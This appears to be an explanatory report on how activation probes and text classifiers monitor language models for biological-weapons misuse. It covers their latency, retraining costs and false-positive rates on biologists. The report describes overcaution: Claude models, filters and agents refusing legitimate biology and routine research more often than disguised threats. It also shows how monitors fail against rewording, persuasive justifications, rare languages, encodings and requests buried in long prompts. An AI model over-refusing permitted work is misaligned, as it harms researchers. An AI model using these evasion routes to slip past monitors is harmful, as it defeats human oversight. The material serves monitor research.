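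*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that gives access to activations in vLLM, an open-source system for running language models. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) compared the plug-in with a new library built for the same purpose. Both were set up to copy every layer's activations to the host computer's memory. Even at one request per second, the plug-in made users wait 10 to 15 times longer for the first token. The new library added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. The comparison comes from the library's developers, and most probes don't need to copy so much data, but it shows how slow a poorly integrated probe could be.

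A well-integrated probe causes little delay. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tested a probe on the model Ling-3.0-flash with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token replies. The probe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5%. When it also checked the prompt, the wait for the first token rose by 0.9% to 2.3%. These delays are still hundreds of times larger than you would expect from a linear probe's operation count.

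A monitor that uses more computation doesn't always add more delay. A small text classifier can check the prompt while the guarded model processes it, so it need not delay the first token. A suffix probe uses less computation than a large text classifier but adds a delay because the guarded model has to process the added question. During the reply, an ordinary probe can score each token as the model produces it, while a text classifier always lags by at least one token. A cascade adds further delay only for the conversations it escalates.

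### Training a probe and replacing it

Training is usually cheap, but long prompts can make it expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that including prompts of up to a million tokens raised the cost of training an attention probe 22-fold. On a model as wide as the larger Gemma, the activations from one layer would take up about 11 GB for a million-token prompt. The team's full set of activations didn't fit in its chips' memory, so it had to build a system to load them in pieces.

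Developers can avoid most of this increase by training only on short prompts with a better pooling rule. The best design trained this way had a weighted test error of 2.50%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. Training also happens once per probe rather than for every conversation, so the 22-fold increase matters most to a team that wants to try thousands of designs, as Kramár and colleagues did with AlphaEvolve.

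Developers also have to keep spending on probes, because each new model generally needs a new one. A probe's weights apply to particular positions in the guarded model's lists of activations. If the next model has a different width or number of layers, the number of weights no longer matches the length of the lists. Even if the dimensions are the same, separate training can give the model a different internal arrangement, so that the old direction for "harmful" represents something else. The study of base and distilled models mentioned earlier found that reuse is more promising when one model is derived from another. Even then, the developer has to retest the probe and its threshold.

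A text classifier avoids this problem because its input is text, which has the same form whichever model wrote it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used text classifiers based on Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Their research probe used activations from Sonnet 4, but the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5, so it needed a probe for that model. A text classifier still needs maintenance, because a new model may write differently or attract new kinds of attack. A change in policy can require retraining either kind of monitor.

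When a developer moves to a new model, it can reuse the probe's labeled training conversations, but it has to run them all through the new model, retrain the probe and choose a new threshold. This takes little computation compared with serving millions of users. Timing is a bigger problem, because the developer can't finish the probe until the new model is nearly final, and late changes to the model may shift its activations. A company that offers several models also has to maintain a probe for each, whereas one text classifier can cover them all.

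## How many legitimate biology requests do these monitors block?

Averaged over all users, these monitors block very few legitimate biology requests. Anthropic's recent systems have flagged fewer than one request in a thousand. But biologists can be blocked much more often than the average user, and Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly all biology requests when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate depends on who is asking, what the developer has decided to restrict, and how accurate the monitor is.

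### Why biologists can fare worse than the average

Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. It therefore flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones:

share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

Even if a monitor caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only 2% of its flags would be correct, so better detection would hardly help. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would help more, leaving about 500 false flags and raising the share of correct flags to 16%. That share also depends on how common harmful requests are, which developers can only estimate. With 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100 and the original false positive rate, it would also be 16%. In all these cases, a single flag is weak evidence that a user meant harm.

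Five thousand false flags in 10 million exchanges is one in 2,000, which sounds tolerable. But a monitor for biological weapons has little reason to flag a recipe or a cover letter, so the false flags fall mostly on people who ask about biology. Suppose biologists send 1% of the traffic, or 100,000 exchanges, and receive all 5,000 false flags. The monitor then blocks 5% of their requests, a hundred times the average rate. For any group of users,

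group's false positive rate ≈ overall rate × (group's share of false flags / group's share of traffic)

The monitor can block an even larger share of harmless requests in some fields of biology. If virologists and toxicologists sent 0.1% of the traffic and received half the false flags, it would block 25% of their harmless requests.

These numbers are invented, but Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers showed a similar gap. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points but wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions.

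### Refusal rates in Anthropic's systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the refusal rate on production traffic for four successive systems:

| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and reply | 0.073% | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 0.050% | 500 |

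The newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% is only about a third lower than that of the team's own version of the older design, in the first row. The team instead compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from Sharma and colleagues, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The system with the probe refused more requests than either of the two systems before it, which used only text classifiers.

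That increase is weak evidence against probes, because the systems monitored different models at different times and so received different requests. The newest figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on the scores.

The same trial shows how much a cascade can protect harmless users from a probe's mistakes. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. If Anthropic had used the probe alone to block requests at that threshold, it would have refused about 110 times as many. To avoid this, a probe working alone would need a much higher threshold, and would miss more attacks.

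The research probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, but the paper doesn't report how much more often or explain why. The reason may be that a linear probe responds largely to the subject of a conversation, while a fine-tuned language model can better judge what the user is asking for. This explanation fits the earlier results on Bio-Conv, where several probe designs did badly once the harmless conversations were also about biology.

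The second stage may not fully correct the problem, because the production system's final score for an escalated exchange weights the probe at 55% and the text classifier at 45%. If the probe scores virology too highly, it sends more virologists' exchanges to the second stage and also raises their final scores.

### What everyday chat can't reveal about a monitor

The team set every monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, so the monitors have the same average flag rate on everyday conversation, but they can flag different conversations.

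For example, suppose a collection has 100,000 harmless conversations, 500 of them about biology. Two monitors each flag 100:

| | Biology conversations flagged | Other conversations flagged | Overall rate | Rate within biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 5 | 95 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Monitor B | 50 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% |

Monitor B would block ten times as many biologists as the other monitor, but a developer who checked only the overall rate would think the two were equally safe to deploy.

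Breaking the flags down by subject would show this difference, but everyday chat contains too little specialist biology for a precise estimate. If a monitor flags none of n harmless conversations, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. With no flags in 30 harmless conversations about professional virology, the true rate could be as high as 10%. To show that the rate was below 0.05%, a developer would need about 6,000 harmless virology conversations with no flags.

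Thresholds calibrated on public chat logs may not predict even the average refusal rate on a company's own traffic. The first two systems in the table of refusal rates had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A product sold mainly to laboratories could instead have a refusal rate above 0.1%.

A better approach is to collect harmless biology conversations separately and set a separate limit on false alarms for them. Kramár and colleagues did something similar for cyberattacks by weighting false alarms on harmless security questions separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues suggest training on data that better represents production traffic, and on synthetic examples written to teach the intended boundary between allowed and blocked requests.

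### How Fable 5 blocked almost all of biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside a restricted version called Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with stricter safeguards. When Fable 5 received certain requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the system handed them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. After this handoff, called a fallback, the user may still get an answer, but not from the model they chose.

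In June, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests. It put fallbacks at fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all restricted subjects, CMOtech UK reported. In August, Anthropic said it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Both statements can be true, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. But a biologist who read only the June figure would have expected occasional interruptions and found the model almost unusable for work.

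The launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Users also reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. The over-blocking became a running joke.

Anthropic blocked so much because its model was very capable and its classifier was imprecise. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone developing a weapon. The company released the model with biology mostly blocked instead of holding it back from everyone while it improved the classifier. It estimated that waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months. People who used the model for other work got it sooner, but the classifier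 blocked legitimate requests from biologists.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then retrained the classifier on new data and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content.

Anthropic announced on August 7 that, in its tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The largest improvements were for everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

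The 85% is a relative reduction in blocked biology requests. Suppose the original classifier blocked 95% of biology requests. An 85% reduction would leave 0.95 × 0.15, or about 14%, still blocked. If professional research made up 14% of biology requests, the new classifier could block every research request and still achieve the reported reduction. Like the June figure, the 85% is an average, so it is a poor measure of how often researchers are blocked.

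Anthropic's later description of the 85% makes this reading more plausible. The August announcement described it as a drop in biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a drop in how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to Opus models after the September release, although Anthropic had begun to give vetted scientists access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

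### Detector error and deliberate policy

Some of Fable 5's blocks were mistakes by the classifier, and others were exactly what Anthropic intended. From the user's side they look the same, but they have different remedies:

| Blocked request | Reason for the block | What would unblock it |
|---|---|---|
| A virologist's question about a research method | Anthropic restricts virology as dual-use | A change in policy, or vetted access |
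| A student's question close to the border | The safety margin covers it | A more precise classifier, which would let Anthropic narrow the margin |
| A patient's question about a routine lab result, after the August update | The classifier made a mistake | A more accurate classifier |

Blocking requests in the safety margin is partly a policy choice and partly a result of classifier error. Anthropic chooses to block them because its classifier can't reliably distinguish them from dual-use requests. A less accurate classifier needs a wider margin.

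A simple model shows how quickly the margin can shrink. Suppose a classifier's scores for dual-use requests average 1 and its scores for harmless questions near the border average 0. Both sets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s. To catch 99% of the dual-use requests, the developer has to set the threshold at

threshold = 1 − 2.33 · s

If s is 0.5, the threshold is −0.16, and the classifier blocks 63% of the harmless questions. If better training halves s to 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.42 and the classifier blocks only 5% of them. It still blocks 99% of the dual-use requests, including those from vaccine researchers, because the developer sets the threshold to block that share.

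A perfect detector would therefore have solved only part of the problem with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in the same month as the new classifier, states that life science research tasks "are currently blocked in our most capable model". The company used its Mythos and Opus models for the work described there.

Later results suggest how much help this policy withholds from researchers. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. Users of Fable 5.1, which is the same model, can't get this help.

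The policy is still defensible. A biologist whose request falls back to Opus 5 is no worse off than if Anthropic had never released Fable 5, while a single successful weapons project could kill many people. Whether this risk justifies blocking drug research requests depends on how much the model would help an attacker. Detection statistics can't settle that question, because they only measure how accurately a monitor carries out the policy the developer chose.

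### How often models refuse harmless biology questions

Models differed widely on the restricted biology prompts in BioTIER, an expert-written set that also includes 144 harmless prompts that a model should always answer. Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to each of the 52 models ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and a group of others answered between 86.3% and 89.4%.

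The harmless prompts cover 24 themes, with six prompts each. Ten of the themes lie close to restricted subjects, such as how viruses evolve, how laboratories keep pathogens contained, and the history of weapons programmes. The other 14 are ordinary biology. The researchers counted a prompt as refused if a model declined it in at least seven of ten attempts:

| Model | Refused near the border (of 60) | Refused in ordinary biology (of 84) |
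|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

Marshall and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are too strict on borderline requests but do not restrict biology broadly. The counts mostly support this, but refusing 12% of ordinary biology requests is still a lot. Sonnet 4.6 declined three of the six prompts about protein engineering, none of which was meant to be borderline. Claude models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, which probably affects students and teachers most.

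Some of this over-refusal seems avoidable. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts and Opus 4.8 refused 94.9%, but Sonnet 4.6 refused at least ten percentage points more of the harmless prompts than Opus 4.8 did. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose by 28 points, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points.

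The improvement in Gemini probably came from a separate filter in the API, the interface through which software uses the model. The filter accounted for none of Gemini's refusals in May but nearly all of them in July. This suggests that a monitor can block many more dangerous questions without blocking many more harmless ones, at least when the questions are direct and come one at a time.

However, BioTIER may be easier than real traffic. Its harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its restricted ones, so a monitor could score well by flagging long, practical requests, which real scientists routinely send. The test also counts refusals as correct on 149 prompts about dual-use research, because it is scored for a general user. Many virologists would consider some of those refusals false positives.

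### Agents refuse routine research more often than disguised threats

Professional work gives a much less favourable picture. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested agents, which are models that can open files, run software and carry out a task in many steps. Fourteen experts wrote two sets of tasks:

- 61 routine tasks come from published research. They have a legitimate purpose, but often contain alarming vocabulary. In one, the agent has to design molecules that bind to a toxin, much as a scientist developing an antivenom would.
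- 46 red-team tasks are fictional requests that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard. An agent usually has to analyse the attached data to find it.

The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, running each three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate work more often than the concealed threats. Claude Opus models refused most often on both sets.

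GPT-5.5's refusal rate varied greatly with the type of request. It answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless questions, but 44% of the routine research tasks in this test were refused. The provider's filter blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. In most combinations, filters caused most of the refusals, often before the model had looked at the data.

The difference between the two refusal rates grew with the biosafety level of the work, at least from level 1 to level 3. These levels set how strictly a laboratory must contain the organisms it handles. Scientists who work on more dangerous pathogens, including those trying to prevent outbreaks, therefore seem to be affected more.

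Agents also make each false positive more expensive, because one refusal can ruin a long task. If a monitor wrongly blocks each step with probability r, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k steps fails is

P(task interrupted) = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If a monitor wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate steps, a 20-step task has a 64% chance of being blocked at least once, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because all the steps in a task concern the same subject. Fewer tasks would therefore be blocked, but some would be blocked repeatedly.

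Wintermute and colleagues argue that the filters react to surface vocabulary. The stronger evidence for this is that the systems usually refused more of the legitimate tasks than of the dangerous ones. The paper cites a correlation of 0.91 between refusal rates on the two sets across the 16 combinations, but strict systems refuse more of everything, so the correlation could be high even if each system recognised most of the threats.

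Even that result partly reflects the test's design, because the team chose routine tasks that contain alarming words and wrote threats that avoid them. A developer therefore can't use the rates to estimate what proportion of real biologists' requests a filter blocks. But the test does show that a filter can block many legitimate requests and still miss the threats it is meant to stop.

The team also asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe, not to perform it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks in this setting, compared with 13% when they had to carry them out. The gain is small, and the filters had already blocked so many runs that few real decisions were left to study. Still, the result suggests that a model that reasons about the data may catch some threats that a quick check of the prompt misses.

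The study doesn't examine how each provider's filter works, so its results don't compare probes with text classifiers. A probe could do better on such tasks if it kept scoring while the agent analysed the data, because the model's activations might then contain evidence of a hazard that is absent from the prompt. But a probe that blocked the task at the first alarming word would make the same mistake as the filters.

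### When experts could disagree about the label

All these error rates depend on correct labels, but the correct label for a borderline request may be unclear. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide a useful example in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* because their classifier made so few errors that they could examine each one.

BioSafe-Guard is a small text classifier that screens prompts for requests to design toxic proteins. It is a language model trained on biomedical papers, then fine-tuned on 300 toxin-design prompts and 300 harmless protein-design prompts. In a test on other prompts of both kinds, it blocked three of 300 harmless ones (1.0%) and missed seven of 631 toxin-design ones (1.1%).

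Two general-purpose text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, did much worse on the same harmless prompts, blocking 11.3% and 9.3% of them. Both caught fewer of the toxin requests, too. Giving the open model GPT-OSS-120B a general safety instruction raised its refusals of the harmless prompts from 0.4% to 18.2%. Training a monitor on the right subject can therefore remove many false positives.

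The 1.0% probably still underestimates how often the monitors block requests from working toxicologists. When the team prepared the harmless prompts, it tried to remove any that mentioned toxins, pathogens or the properties that make pathogens dangerous, but many legitimate researchers can't avoid mentioning them.

The ten errors all involved proteins with a medical, agricultural or research use. Seven were missed requests for proteins that a public database lists as toxins, which is why the team labelled the requests harmful. Scientists also study these proteins for purposes such as new medicines, and the prompts read like ordinary protein design. The other three errors were false alarms. The database doesn't label those proteins as toxins, but they come from sources that the classifier associates with danger.

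BioSafe-Guard gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.5. Lowering this threshold would have done little to reduce the misses, because five of the seven missed prompts scored below 0.02. The classifier could only have learned to block those five from training data that labeled similar requests as harmful, and that would probably have made it block more medical research requests too.

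Some of the seven prompts may not have deserved the harmful label. The team checked the models' replies with software that predicts whether a protein is plausible and whether it is toxic. For two of the prompts, no reply passed both checks. This evidence is weak, because only two or three models had produced a plausible protein for either prompt, but it suggests that a database entry is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a request is.

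Better activations or a larger text classifier can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because a probe would learn whichever definition of danger it was trained on, whether from the database's labels or Anthropic's constitution. Tests often reduce the problem by leaving out difficult cases, as BioTIER and the high-stakes datasets do. This makes scores easier to interpret, but a deployed monitor has to classify the difficult cases too.

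Disputed labels also limit how precisely anyone can measure a low false positive rate. In the BioSafe-Guard test, the ten debatable prompts made up about 1% of the total. If experts disagree about how to label 1% of borderline requests, a developer can't establish a false positive rate of 0.05% on borderline requests until someone decides which experts' labels to use.

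## Do probes still work when a request is reworded, translated or buried in a long conversation?

A well-designed probe can find a harmful request inside a prompt of nearly a million tokens, and it usually still works when the request is translated into a widely used language. However, probes lose much of their accuracy on requests phrased unlike their training examples, and comparable text classifiers lose about as much. Both kinds of monitor can miss a hazard that is in attached data or emerges only across several conversations.

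### Why new wording might not matter

The pharmacology student could ask the same question about snake venom in formal English, slang or Korean. The guarded model has to identify what the student wants before it can answer, so its activations should represent the same meaning each time. A probe that detects this meaning would work even on wordings absent from its training data.

This hopeful argument depends on the model representing the danger of a request equally well in every form, and on the probe learning to detect that danger. But training favours whatever separates the examples most easily. If most of the harmful examples are blunt instructions and most of the harmless ones are polite questions, the probe may learn to detect bluntness instead. Anthropic's 2024 bioweapons classifiers learned such a shortcut, treating a style of writing as a sign of safety.

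### Probes often learn surface cues

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how far probes rely on such cues in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the last token's activations, using one public collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were right at least 98.8% of the time on new examples from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other harmful collections.

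The team then investigated what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar collections, so a probe can score highly on them without detecting harm. The team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. Probes on three of the models classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

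These results show that phrasing and vocabulary can cause false alarms. They are weaker evidence that rewording hides a harmful request, because the team rephrased only the harmless versions. The word-counting classifier was tested only on familiar data, so it might have failed just as badly on new collections. The team also measured accuracy at a single threshold, so some of the missed requests may have scored higher than harmless ones without reaching it.

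When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the requests in each collection. The probes had not learned to use the information that let the models recognise harm.

One remedy is to ask the model to classify the request before the probe scores it, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did with their suffix probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested this on 13 safety datasets, holding each out of training in turn as the test set. Adding a short instruction after the user's message raised average AUROC by up to about 0.04 and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. For example, a Llama model's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 on one collection of harmful requests.

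Instructing the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B" worked about as well as instructing it to sort them into malicious and benign. Naming the real categories helped mainly at low false positive rates. So the gain can't come from alarming words in the instruction, which partly answers Wang and colleagues' objection about trigger words. But David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

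### When the topic is the same but the purpose differs

Topic is probably the surface cue that matters most in biology. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested how well probes distinguish a harmful request from legitimate work on the same subject. The main test used 70 synthetic pairs of requests, which Schwarz reviewed by hand. Probes on five models had AUROCs above 0.99 on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

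Yet in 83% to 93% of the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. A single threshold can still fail, because the topic can change the score more than the purpose does. Suppose a harmful request about toxins scores 9 and a legitimate one scores 7, while a harmful request about fraud scores 5 and a legitimate one scores 3. The ranking within each pair is right, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also blocks the legitimate toxin request.

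Two word-counting classifiers did much worse on the same pairs, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* supports this, since its probes beat a text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on average where alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless prompts. But a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in that dataset caught only 19% to 34% in another.

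Better training data can fix much of this. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs from three of the models, AUROC rose to at least 0.98 on pairs held out of training. Probes trained on the main set also scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore already contained the relevant information. Matched pairs also helped text-based classifiers, which reached 0.91 to 0.96 on the main set. A biology developer should therefore include such pairs in the training data for any monitor it trains.

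### Rewording the harmful request

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested rewording more directly, using 15 open models and 2,248 altered requests. Some harmful requests used slang, dialect, technical terms or misspellings, and others came with a persuasive justification or a jailbreak. The harmless requests contained alarming words or resembled jailbreaks. In both groups, the wording therefore tended to suggest the wrong classification.

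The team trained probes and simple text classifiers on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples. Two of the text classifiers used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a small separate model computes to summarise a text. Llama Guard 3 was trained separately. For each guarded model, the team set every monitor to flag the same share of harmless requests as that model refused, typically 4.5%.

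| Monitor | AUROC on altered requests | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word-counting classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| The guarded model's own refusals | – | 32% |

On a separate test set from the same sources as the training data, all six classifiers in the table had an AUROC of at least 0.96. On the altered requests, the probes did no better than classifiers built on a small model's summary of the text. The second result is hard to reconcile with the hopeful argument, at least for simple probes.

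The linear probe did outperform the linear classifier on sentence embeddings when requests included a persuasive justification. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher, with a clear lead on all 15 models. This advantage could matter for biology, where an attacker can easily claim a respectable purpose. But the probe needed all 2,000 examples of each kind to achieve it.

These probes used the last token of the user's request. A simpler probe on the last token before the reply caught more of the harmful requests (44%), but its score largely followed whether the guarded model would refuse. The team checked this with requests that one model refused and another did not. The scores at this position depended on which model refused, which should not happen if the probe measures only how harmful a request is.

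Such a probe is least useful when a developer most needs it, because wording that gets the model to answer also lowers the probe's score. The models refused only about 5% of the requests that included a persuasive justification. Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that pool scores across the whole prompt, so their results may underestimate how well the designs that developers use in products work.

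Research on typing errors suggests that how a probe pools activations across tokens can matter a great deal. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured the effect of about three ordinary typos in a message. A typo rotated the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. The result of a probe that uses only one token therefore depends heavily on whether there is a typo nearby.

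At a 1% false positive rate, the errors lowered a single-token probe's true positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. A larger classifier on the same token lost just as much, while attention and MultiMax probes lost only about half a percentage point. When errors affected about half the main words in a message, attention and MultiMax probes lost about four points, but a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 17. The single-token probe's AUROC barely reflected its drop in true positive rate, falling only from 0.998 to 0.993.

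The researchers also found a fix for single-token probes that needs little extra compute. They added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message and trained the probe on the last of these, where the typing errors had little remaining effect. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6, while training on messages with typing errors reduced it only to 3.7. All of these probe tests used one Llama model.

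### Translation and encoding

The most direct evidence about translated biology requests is the 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues. They translated one of their synthetic sets of bioweapons prompts into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some of it in formats such as base64, which represents data as letters and digits. The feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, and the raw-activation classifier had 0.90. The gap was smaller on the untranslated prompts.

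The team also gave a harmless example, a question about the long-term effects of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier classified it differently depending on whether the user wrote in full sentences or text-message shorthand. The feature-based classifier correctly classified both versions as harmless. It may have done better because features can respond to a concept in any language, but not all of them do. Kantamneni and colleagues' English "living room" feature did not respond to French. The team also combined languages and encodings in one score, so it is unclear which caused the gap.

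*Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) found that probes can detect encoded content well when the guarded model understands the encoding. This fits the argument that probes can still work when the wording changes, provided the model represents the meaning.

Some evidence suggests that probes can still work when a request is translated into another natural language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. Even so, a linear score computed from the models' activations and based on ten common languages usually separated harmful from harmless requests in the rarer languages with an AUROC above 0.85.

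Harmful requests scored lower in the rarer languages, so a threshold set on common languages could miss them. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved the threshold. A developer could do this for many languages with little effort, but so few examples aren't enough to show that the false positive rate is very low.

The harmless requests in that study were plainly harmless. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether the result would hold when harmless requests resembled harmful ones. They trained probes on English and applied them to machine translations in nine other languages. These are the AUROCs for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters:

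| Language | Plainly harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In Amharic, the probe was barely better than guessing. A second model showed the same pattern. Poor translation probably explains only part of the drop in performance. Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored about equally on a quality check, yet the probe lost ten times as much AUROC in Telugu as in Vietnamese. The model also splits each word into many more tokens in some of these languages, which may weaken the evidence at the last token, the only one this probe used.

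The harmful prompts also differed between the two columns, so the harmless prompts may not explain the whole drop. The result is still a concern for biology, where difficult harmless requests sound much like harmful ones. A probe that passes an easy multilingual test could still block many requests from Swahili-speaking doctors or miss harmful requests in Swahili.

Text classifiers also have trouble with languages other than English. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the developers of two classifiers report coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but much of the training data is machine-translated from English. Independent tests found that classifiers handled toxic text in other languages poorly, and that mixing languages in one request led to more unsafe replies from models. None of these studies compares probes with text classifiers on the same translated biology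 requests, so neither method has a proven advantage on them.

### A short request in a very long prompt

Length is a simpler problem than wording, because the words of the request can stay the same. The main danger is that the harmless text around the request dilutes the probe's score. This is most severe with mean pooling, which averages the scores of all the tokens. For example, suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that score 8 each, the harmless tokens around it score −2 each, and the threshold is 0. The mean is 0.5 in a prompt of 400 tokens, which is above the threshold, but −0.33 in a prompt of 600. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 of an entirely harmless prompt. Each harmful token would need a score of about 18,000 to bring that mean up to the threshold.

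Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. Even if each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the passage receives only 10% of the total attention in the 900,000-token prompt. The score is then about −1, so the probe misses the passage. A probe that uses the highest-scoring ten-token window still gives a score of 8, however long the prompt is.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyberattack requests on long prompts and on conversations of several turns. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. Some of the conversations became harmful, and others only discussed security.

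| Monitor | Long prompts: attacks missed | Long prompts: harmless flagged | Several turns: attacks missed | Several turns: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, highest EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 14.8% |
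| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The mean probe missed almost every attack in the long prompts. The rolling-window attention probe, which the team selected, missed 3%, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The team had trained this probe only on shorter prompts, so the improvement came from the pooling rule. Text classifiers can also fail on long prompts. Flash Lite missed more than half of the attacks in long prompts but only 11% of those in short ones.

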